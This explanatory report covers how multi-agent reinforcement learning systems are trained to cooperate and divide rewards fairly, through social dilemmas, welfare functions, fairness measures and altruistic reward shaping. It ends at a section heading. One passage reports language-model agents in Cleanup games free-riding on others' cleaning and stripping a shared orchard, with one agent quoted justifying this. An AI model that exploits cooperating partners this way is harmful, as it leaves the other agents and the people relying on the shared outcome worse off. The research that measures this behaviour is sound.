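# How multi-agent AI systems are trained or instructed to cooperate and share outcomes fairly

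## Why self-interested learning agents fail to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their interests often partly conflict. Each agent may do best by taking while the others contribute, but if every agent takes, all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Social scientists call this a social dilemma, and overfishing is a familiar example. Researchers study how to get AI agents to cooperate in these dilemmas and divide the proceeds fairly. Early experiments used small neural networks that started with no knowledge of the game. Language models now play versions of the same games.

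The basic terms come from the single-agent case. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode (one run of the game), usually with later rewards discounted, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

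A Markov game extends this to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all the agents do at that step. In most of the games below, each agent also sees only part of the state, typically a window of squares around itself. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts such games by their rewards. In a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, in a competitive game one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a mixed-motive game each agent has its own reward and their interests partly align. Learning is harder in all of these games than it is for one agent alone, because each agent's improvement changes the environment the others are learning in. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive games, and they have a further problem that better learning does not solve.

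### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the simplest version, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: *T* = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, *R* = 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* = 2 the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* = 1 the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

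Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give four conditions for a game of this shape to count as a social dilemma:

- *R* > *P*: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*: mutual cooperation beats being the one who cooperates alone.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being the victim.
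- *T* > *R* (greed), or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

An agent may defect out of greed, to exploit a partner who cooperates, or out of fear that its partner will defect. Both reasons are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *S* = 1, *P* = 0) involves only greed, since a player who is sure its partner will defect does better by cooperating. Stag Hunt (*R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0) involves only fear, so an agent that was sure its partner would cooperate would have no reason to defect. Reliable information about the partner would therefore be enough for cooperation in Stag Hunt, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator yields the highest payoff, 5.

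The payoffs in the table fail the third condition, a strict inequality, because 2 × 3 equals 5 + 1. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, omit that condition from their definition for any number of players, and the payoffs meet the remaining conditions. They compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, and a higher payoff than cooperating while everyone else defects. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. A Schelling diagram, which plots the two payoffs against the number of other cooperators, shows which of these motives is present.

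### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Leibo and colleagues criticise matrix games mainly for treating cooperation as a single act, when in practice it is a property of a whole policy, spread over many steps and usually a matter of degree. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones. The researcher plays these policies against each other, records the long-run returns, and checks whether the resulting *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* satisfy the four conditions. The researcher also has to decide where cooperation ends and defection begins, which Leibo and colleagues do by setting thresholds on some measure of behaviour.

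In their Gathering game, Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired a beam. Two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and two hits from the beam put a rival out of play for a while. The researchers varied how fast apples came back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and let two independent learners train for 40 million steps. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. Hits earned no points, but firing still benefited an agent because a removed rival could not collect apples.

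*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies larger groups and a resource that the agents can destroy. In its commons game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have picked bare. An agent that takes an apple gets all of its value but bears only a share of the lost regrowth, so an individual usually does better by taking one, however low the stock is. An agent alone on the map bears the whole loss, and it learned to harvest sustainably.

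Groups of agents did not learn to harvest sustainably at first. For about 900 episodes they moved almost at random and collected plenty of apples. Then each agent became good at finding apples, and this made the stock collapse around halfway through each episode. At the low point, the agents gathered less than half as much as they had when acting randomly. The totals recovered from roughly episode 1,500, but only because the agents had learned to hit each other with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, so fewer of them were harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues switched the beam off, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

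Apple-picking of this sort is a commons dilemma, in which each agent must hold back from something that would benefit it. The other broad class is the public-goods dilemma, in which an agent must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone shares. Both reward defection immediately and spread the damage over the future. This makes them hard for a learning algorithm as well as for a selfish agent, because the link between an apple eaten now and an empty field 300 steps later is a noisy learning signal.

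### Cleanup, Harvest and Coins

Three small games on a grid recur through this literature.

Cleanup is the public-goods game. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat in a field, and the apples' growth depends on how clean a river is. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, with five agents, waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they don't grow at all. Every episode starts above that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river, which earns no points, before anyone can eat. In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such games that runs fast on graphics processors, apples start growing only if at least three agents cooperate. Once enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in the field. This incentive is greed in the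 technical sense above.

Harvest is the commons game, a descendant of the one Perolat and colleagues used. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance that an empty spot regrows an apple at each step is 0.05 if three or more apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and zero if none do. A patch that loses its last apple stays dead until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The SocialJax version uses lower rates (0.025, 0.005 and 0.001), so scores from different papers are not comparable. On its open map, a single defector can severely harm everyone else by taking the last apples that the others were leaving alone, so the main motive for defecting is fear that someone else will.

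Coins, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, has two agents and coins in two colours, one colour for each agent. *D3C* (2020) uses a 5 × 5 grid and episodes of 500 steps. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore adds 1 to the joint total, while taking the other agent's subtracts 1, so if both agents pick up every coin they see, the gains and losses roughly cancel. Cooperation is much easier to describe here than in Cleanup because it takes no work, and the harm from not cooperating is immediate and falls on one particular agent.

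### Own reward and group reward

The most obvious way to train a group of agents is to let each learn from its own reward, and the next is to give every agent the group's total reward. Guo and colleagues tested both in SocialJax with the same standard learning algorithm, along with mixtures in which a point for another agent counts as a fraction of a point for the agent itself. The table gives mean returns, with the standard deviation after each.

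| Game | Own reward | Others at half weight | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 ± 0 | 1780 ± 340 | 970 ± 90 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 ± 0 | 283 ± 42 | 420 ± 35 |
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 162 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |

Agents trained only on their own reward do badly in every environment, and in Cleanup they earn nothing. An agent that cleans gives up time it could spend collecting apples, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agents are in the field. Hughes and colleagues had earlier found, using a different algorithm, that self-interested agents reached no good outcome in either Cleanup or Harvest.

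Group reward fixes the incentive, since no agent can gain at the group's expense. It is the best of the three settings in Harvest and level with half weight in Coins, but in Cleanup it earns not much more than half of what the mixture earns. The likely cause is the credit-assignment problem. Suppose seven agents share one score and two of them clean the river. When the apples grow, the cleaners and the agents that did nothing useful all receive the same reward, so they cannot learn from it whose actions helped. Guo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that fits their results, but they did not isolate it experimentally.

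A related difficulty is the lazy-agent problem, in which one agent ends up doing all the work. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes it in two-player tasks and illustrates it with a football team of two that learns from the number of goals it scores. If one player happens to become the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other player shoots. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs.

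This laziness differs from free-riding. A free-rider in Cleanup gains by leaving the work to others, whereas the idle footballer gains nothing and would score higher if it learned to play. Sunehag and colleagues showed laziness in teams controlled by one central learner. They report a different problem for agents that learn separately from a team score, which is that an agent can be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight. Adding agents makes this worse, because most of the reward then has nothing to do with any given agent. Their remedy learns to divide the team's expected return into parts, one per agent, that add up to the total. It beat training each agent on its own reward in SocialJax's Coins and Harvest games but fell short in the harder dilemmas.

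Hughes and colleagues further objected that a designer using group reward may not have access to everyone's rewards, for privacy or other reasons, and that agents trained on a joint score adapt to the particular teammates they trained with.

Agents that can reason about the dilemma can still fail to avoid it. In October 2026, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Five copies of one model played variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules over five trials. Each copy saw only its own score and kept notes between trials. With every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Every team stripped the orchard bare,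 though Claude Opus 5.5 took much longer. The comparisons between models are rough because each game had only three random configurations, but the overall pattern is clear.

### How much, and for whom

The measure of success so far has been the group's total reward, which doesn't show how that reward is divided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while one-sided exploitation gives the exploiter 5 and the other player 1. Both outcomes total 6, so a designer who looked only at the total could not distinguish them. Equality alone is also an inadequate measure, because the self-interested agents in Cleanup have equal outcomes when they all end up with zero apples.

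Guo and colleagues also ran a mixed team in their Cleanup variant, with one agent from each of five different models. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The team gathered more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Something similar happened in the commons game when Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably, and earned more than the others.

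High returns and an even division sometimes occur together. The all-Claude teams had the highest returns and some of the most even ones. Still, Du and colleagues recommend tracking the division separately, for instance with a measure of inequality or the reward of the worst-off agent. That leaves open what counts as a fair division, and an equal split is not always the natural answer. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Both still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other six, although neither has exploited the other.

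## Choosing a standard of fairness and a way to measure it

Suppose three agents could finish an episode with returns of (12, 2, 1), (5, 5, 3) or (4, 4, 4). The first outcome has the highest total, the third is the most even, and the second is in between on both. Choosing among them means deciding how much total reward to give up for a more even division. Researchers usually express that decision as a welfare function, which combines the agents' returns into a single score for the group, and the outcome with the highest score counts as best.

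### The main standards

The utilitarian standard adds up the agents' returns. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the return of the worst-off agent. Proportional fairness, also called Nash welfare, multiplies the returns together. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Standard | Score | (12, 2, 1) | (5, 5, 3) | (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + *R*<sub>3</sub> | **15** | 13 | 12 |
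| Proportional fairness | *R*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub> × *R*<sub>3</sub> | 24 | **75** | 64 |
| Maximin | lowest *R* | 1 | 3 | **4** |

The product depends on percentage gains and losses. Moving from (4, 4, 4) to (5, 5, 3) raises two returns by 25% and lowers one by 25%, and the product rises from 64 to 75. Moving from there to (12, 2, 1) cuts two returns by 60% and 67%, and the product falls to 24. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses this logarithmic form to train agents.

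Proportional fairness comes from telecommunications, where engineers used a slightly different definition to set data rates. Under that definition, an allocation is proportionally fair if, for every feasible alternative, the percentage changes in the agents' returns add up to zero or less. (5, 5, 3) fails this test because switching to (12, 2, 1) changes the returns by +140%, −60% and −67%, which add up to about +13%. The two definitions agree if the agents can also mix outcomes by lottery. A 5% chance of (12, 2, 1) and a 95% chance of (5, 5, 3) give expected returns of (5.35, 4.85, 2.9), whose product is slightly above the 75 for (5, 5, 3).

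Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require three properties of a fair welfare function:

- Impartiality: swapping returns between agents leaves the score unchanged.
- Equity: moving reward from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.
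- Efficiency: the score rises whenever some agent gains and none loses.

Efficiency is on the list because agents can also be equal by all getting nothing, as in Cleanup.

The utilitarian sum lacks equity. If the agent with 12 gives 1 to the agent with 1, the returns become (11, 2, 2) and the sum is still 15. Maximin lacks efficiency, since it gives (4, 4, 4) and (4, 9, 9) the same score. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off agents, and so on upwards. The product has all three properties as long as every return is positive.

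Zimmer and colleagues describe two families of welfare functions that cover the ground between the sum and maximin. The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so that a point counts for more when it goes to an agent lower down. Equal weights would give the sum, and a weight of 1 on the lowest return with 0 on the rest would give maximin. Different weights in between favour different outcomes:

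| Weights, lowest return first | (12, 2, 1) | (5, 5, 3) | (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.8 | **12.4** | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 9.8 | **10** | 9.6 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5 | 6.75 | **7** |

The other family is alpha-fairness, which sums *R*<sup>1−α</sup>/(1−α) over the agents, or log *R* when α = 1. A higher α means a stronger aversion to inequality. Some papers also use α for the altruism weight, which is unrelated. An extra point for an agent with return *R* counts in proportion to *R*<sup>−α</sup>, so a point for an agent with 1 is worth 12 times as much as a point for an agent with 12 when α = 1, and 144 times as much when α = 2. The standard approaches the utilitarian sum as α approaches 0, is proportional fairness at α = 1, and approaches leximin as α grows without limit. In the example, (12, 2, 1) scores highest for α below about 0.3, (5, 5, 3) for α between about 0.3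 and 2.7, and (4, 4, 4) for higher α.

Either family can justify any of the three outcomes, depending on numbers the designer must choose. Zimmer and colleagues say only that the choice depends on the problem.

### Units, starting points and unequal agents

These scores also depend on how the designer counts reward. If every agent gets a bonus of 20 for taking part, the returns become (32, 22, 21), (25, 25, 23) and (24, 24, 24), and the first set now has the highest product. The bonus didn't change what the agents gained from each other, but it made the percentage differences between their returns smaller.

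Bargaining theory deals with this by counting only gains above the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if they reached no agreement. With two agents, the Nash solution maximises (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*V*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>), where *V* is an agent's expected return and *d* is its disagreement value. A bonus that an agent receives with or without an agreement raises *V* and *d* equally, so it doesn't affect the solution.

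The choice of units can also change which outcome ranks highest. If the designer records the third agent's reward in units a tenth of the size, the example becomes (12, 2, 10), (5, 5, 30) and (4, 4, 40). The highest sum is now at (4, 4, 40) and the highest minimum at (5, 5, 30), both different from before. The same outcome still has the highest product, because every product is ten times larger. This makes the product useful when nobody knows how one agent's points compare with another's.

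*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares four bargaining solutions on this and other properties. All four are impartial, and none selects an outcome that could be improved for one agent without making it worse for the other.

| Solution | Aim | Unaffected by units | Unaffected by options nobody chooses | A larger pie never leaves anyone worse off |
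|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | highest product of gains | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to the most each agent could get | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | highest minimum gain | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | highest total | no | yes | no |

No row has three yeses, so a designer who wants one property has to give up another. (The entries for the Nash solution assume that the agents can mix outcomes by lottery.)

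The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution accounts for differences in agents' opportunities, which an equal split does not. Demir and colleagues take a related approach to the two prisoners with different criminal records. Before comparing agents, they rescale each agent's reward to the range between what it gets when agents defect and what it gets when they cooperate. If both prisoners cooperate, their rescaled rewards are equal, whereas comparing their raw prison sentences could penalise one of them for cooperating.

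Equal shares of a resource can also produce unequal benefits. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gives the example of a cake shared by six people. One is diabetic and can safely eat only a little, and another gets no benefit from a slice below a certain size. Six equal slices could harm the first person and be worthless to the second.

None of the standards so far depends on who did the work. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a total according to what each agent contributed. An agent's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the group's total when agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

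A simplified version of Cleanup has one agent that can clean and two that can only harvest. Each harvester collects 6 apples if the cleaner is present and none otherwise. The cleaner adds nothing if it arrives first, 6 apples if it arrives second, and 12 if it arrives last. Each position is equally likely, so the cleaner's share is the average, 6 apples, and the harvesters get 3 each. An equal split would give each agent 4, and without any sharing the cleaner would get nothing.

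The Shapley value is harder to calculate than the other standards because it requires knowing what every subgroup would have earned. Seven agents can form 127 subgroups, and in a game with learned behaviour each subgroup would need its own runs.

### Measures of what a group has done

A single welfare score doesn't show whether a group did badly because it earned little or because it shared unevenly, so experimenters report several measures. Perolat and colleagues introduced the first four in the table for their apple-harvesting commons. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses the last two for work such as cleaning the river.

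| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | total return of the group, divided by the number of steps |
| Equality | one minus the Gini coefficient of the returns |
| Sustainability | average time step at which agents collect their rewards |
| Peace | average number of agents not sitting out after a hit from the beam |
| Contribution (total labour) | average number of agents working at any step |
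| Evenness of labour | the equality score, applied to each agent's work instead of its return |

Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest steadily through an episode of 1,000 steps, and about 100 if they strip the field in the first 200.

Some of these measures can improve while others get worse. When the agents in the commons learned to knock each other out of the game, peace fell while efficiency and sustainability rose. Perolat and colleagues also found more inequality on maps whose layout let an agent keep others out of an area. The two labour measures matter because a group can share its apples evenly while one agent does all the cleaning.

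The Gini coefficient compares every pair of agents. For (12, 2, 1), the gaps between the returns are 10, 11 and 1, which add up to 22. Perolat and colleagues divide this by the number of agents *N* times the total return, which gives 22/(3 × 15), or 0.49. Wei and colleagues divide by *N* − 1 times the total, which gives 22/(2 × 15), or 0.73. The same outcomes therefore get different equality scores:

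| | (12, 2, 1) | (5, 5, 3) | (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, dividing by *N* | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Equality, dividing by *N* − 1 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 1 |

The difference is largest in small groups. If one of two agents takes everything, the equality score is 0.5 with *N* and 0 with *N* − 1. Only the second version can range from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues divide by *N* with seven agents and describe their Gini coefficient as ranging from 0 to 1, but its maximum for seven agents is 6/7, or about 0.86. They report a coefficient near 0.8 for agents trained on total reward in Cleanup. Dividing by *N* − 1 would make it about 0.93, close to the value of 1 that means one agent has everything. Readers comparing papers that use different versions need to multiply the Gini coefficient from the *N* version by *N*/(*N* − 1).

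No conversion fixes the score when returns are negative. Returns of (10, −5, −4) add up to 1, and the *N* − 1 version gives them an equality score of −14. Returns of (−1, −2, −9) give 1.67, higher than the score for perfect equality. The score is undefined if the returns add up to zero, including when every agent's return is zero.

Such returns do occur. In the versions of Cleanup and Harvest that Wei and colleagues used, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Untrained agents in their Cleanup runs fined each other often. Every group had negative returns at the start of training, so an equality curve for that period would mean little.

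The product of returns has a similar weakness. Two negative returns multiply to a positive number, and only positive numbers have logarithms. Xu and colleagues assume positive rewards in their Markov games. For one-shot games, they propose subtracting the lowest possible payoff from every payoff, but this makes the lowest payoff zero, which has no logarithm either.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter averages each agent's rewards across episodes before measuring fairness, or measures fairness in each episode and then averages the scores. Suppose two agents take turns, so that one gets 10 and the other 0 in one episode and the reverse in the next. The equality score (with *N* − 1) is 0 in every episode, but each agent averages 5 over time, which is an even split. Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to expected returns, so turn-taking counts as fair. This suits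 agents that interact repeatedly, but not a pair that plays only once.

### When agents hold different standards

A designer who trains the whole group can choose one welfare function for every agent, but agents from different developers may have different ones. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and show that it can stop agents from cooperating even though each learned to cooperate in training.

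Their simplest example is a repeated game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The difficulty in this game is that there are several good outcomes. It is not a social dilemma, since neither player can gain by letting the other down. Bach has the higher total, 5 against 4, so the utilitarian player always chooses it. Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1, so the maximin player always chooses that. If these two players meet, they both get nothing. The product of the payoffs is 4 for either outcome, but if the players toss a coin that both can see, their expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5.

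The lopsided payoffs cause the trouble. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, the coin toss would be best by every impartial welfare function. Impartiality also rules out some demands in lopsided games. For example, no impartial standard justifies holding out for (1, 11) when (15, 10) is available.

The other test was a variant of Coins in which two coins appear at a time, a cooperation coin and a disagreement coin. Both agents have to step on the cooperation coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the disagreement coin. The agents' combined gain is highest if they always go for the cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, the agent that gains less can take a disagreement coin now and then.

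Stastny and colleagues trained agents on these two games, and on the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins for comparison. One of their algorithms adapts Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate form of tit-for-tat. It trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and switches to the second when the partner seems to defect. Some agents maximised the total payoff, and others the total minus a penalty for inequality. In the second algorithm, LOLA, each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect the other's next learning step. LOLA has no explicit welfare function.

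They then paired agents from separate training runs. Each pair scored 0 if cooperation broke down and 1 if the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the standards in use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, the agents generally cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the concert game and the new coin game, scores fell slightly when the partners had the same standard and steeply when they had different ones. Tit-for-tat agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82 in the new coin game, but one pairing with different standards scored 0.12.

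In the concert game, the agents failed because they had no way to respond to the mismatch, though they did not mistake it for defection. In the coin game, when an agent took a disagreement coin to even things out, its partner mistook this for defection and punished it.

The evidence that conflicting fairness standards harm cooperation is stronger for tit-for-tat than for LOLA. Almost all the LOLA policies in the new coin game were close to the egalitarian outcome, so those labelled utilitarian differed little from the rest, and pairing the two kinds did little extra damage. However, the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's reward functions, which agents from rival companies might not.

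The proposed remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one, picks again from its list if its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, and punishes only behaviour that it still judges to be defection. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. In the coin game, replacing the inequality-averse partner with one that accepted both welfare functions raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and two agents that each accepted both scored 0.91.

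However, a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either standard will follow the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts only that one. A developer therefore has a reason to let its agent accept more standards to avoid a breakdown, but also to limit them so that the agent's partners follow the standard the developer prefers.

Stastny and colleagues argue that a cleverer algorithm cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose that always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky are both equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone. A player who holds out for Bach against a partner committed to Stravinsky can then earn at most 2 a round, the same as it would earn by giving in. If the partner were accommodating enough to let it earn more, the player would gain by holding out, and the partner's policy would no longer be part of an equilibrium.

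A lottery that both agents can see solves part of the problem by ensuring that they never act on different plans. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) uses one to choose among joint plans for two agents travelling through a network. But the odds depend on the objective, and the paper compares the same four bargaining solutions, which can lead to different plans, so the agents would have to agree on a solution before drawing lots.

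The same conflict can arise in richer games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy so that players benefit from disarming. A small version in which two players border the same neutral province has two efficient equilibria. A different player gets the province in each, and each player prefers the equilibrium where it gets the province itself.

Language models can argue about standards of fairness. In April 2026, Chaki and colleagues had pairs of agents based on LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 negotiate over three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent had documents describing an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's concern for the worst off. The other had no framework, or had instructions or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. The final allocation sometimes met fairness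 criteria that neither agent's own proposal had met. The agents with a framework didn't consistently follow it, so developers can't assume that an agent given a standard in this way will negotiate by it.

Chaki and colleagues connect the difficulty to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. But the theorem covers rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and it doesn't imply that any particular pair of negotiators will fail to agree.

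Splitting resources evenly is an obvious compromise that can waste them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied negotiations between agents with different projects and a shared pool of resources, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Both agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in 48.8% of those rounds another allocation would have been better for them jointly. The paper interprets equal splitting as a shortcut that lets the agents avoid finding out what each of them needs. Showing that equal splitting caused the waste would require comparing the 48.8% with the failure rate for unequal requests.

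People also use simple rules of this kind. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players trading coloured chips tended to offer one chip for one chip, while some agents based on GPT-4o offered more than they asked for. Bayesian agents, which choose offers by estimating probabilities, had many trades rejected but still gained the largest surplus. It is unclear whether people would keep offering even trades to such partners.

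## Adding concern for others to each agent's reward

A welfare function scores an outcome for the whole group, but an agent normally learns only from its own reward. Reward shaping is one way to bring that reward closer to the group's welfare. The designer leaves the game unchanged and adds a term to each agent's training reward that depends on what happens to the others. Researchers call the points from the game the extrinsic reward and the added term the intrinsic reward. They still judge a group by its extrinsic reward.

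These additions to the reward resemble models that social scientists use for people. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) draws on interdependence theory, from social psychology. The theory holds that people respond to payoffs as they personally value them, which can differ from the payoffs in the rules.

### A weighted sum of rewards

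Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train an agent on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

trained reward = (1 − *w*) × own reward + *w* × partner's reward

Here *w* is the altruism weight. An agent with *w* = 0 is selfish, one with *w* = 0.5 values both rewards equally, and one with *w* = 1 ignores its own. The table applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report.

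| Agent's choice, partner's choice | Points (agent, partner) | Trained reward, *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At *w* = 0.4 the agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, which makes the game Chicken. Cooperating is better whatever the partner does only when *w* is above 0.5. But an agent with that much altruism will cooperate even with a selfish partner, getting 1 point while the partner gets 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk and suggest that designers consider using agents in social dilemmas that cooperate only when their partner does.

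Their own results are about Stag Hunt, where an agent defects only out of fear that its partner will. Suppose that each agent earns 2 if they hunt together, an agent that forages always earns 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 0.75. With an altruism weight of *w*, the threshold falls to 0.75 × (1 − *w*), which is 0.375 when the agent weights both rewards equally. The threshold falls because the altruistic agent counts its partner's loss if it leaves the partner to hunt alone, and if it hunts alone itself, the partner's reward of 1 partly makes up for its own loss.

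Lowering the threshold for one agent can be enough to change what both do, because if the altruistic agent hunts more often, hunting becomes worthwhile for a selfish partner too. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of the two-player game, making one agent altruistic worked almost as well as making both altruistic. The altruistic agent also scored more points, so a designer who cared only about that agent's score would still have a reason to train it this way.

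With five agents, the result depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with the fifth, making the fifth agent altruistic greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with each other, one altruist had little influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which each agent's effort reduces its own reward, but everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort any agent makes. Even five altruists coordinated poorly in that game.

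Whether a single altruist helps also depends on how easily agents can discover cooperation by accident. In one grid game, a plant gives 1 point to an agent that picks it young, but 2 points to both agents if either waits for it to mature. A single altruist helped because its partner often came across mature plants while moving at random. In another game, a stag chases the nearest agent and hurts it unless both agents step on the stag together. The agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, so one altruist made little difference.

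Altruism can also slow learning. An agent's actions often have only a weak effect on the others' rewards, so adding those rewards to its own makes the learning signal noisier. This is a milder form of the credit-assignment problem with group reward.

For larger groups, Du and colleagues describe a version that mixes an agent's own reward with the group's average. Peysakhovich and Lerer also used the average, because with the sum, an agent in a large group would hardly take its own reward into account. The scale of the altruism weight varies between papers. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates the weight from agents' behaviour and uses a scale from −1 to 1, where equal concern is 1 instead of 0.5. An agent with a negative weight gains from harming others.

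All these versions give the same weight to a point of reward whether it goes to the richest or the poorest of the other agents, so they encourage agents to help others without favoring an even division.

### Penalties for being behind or ahead

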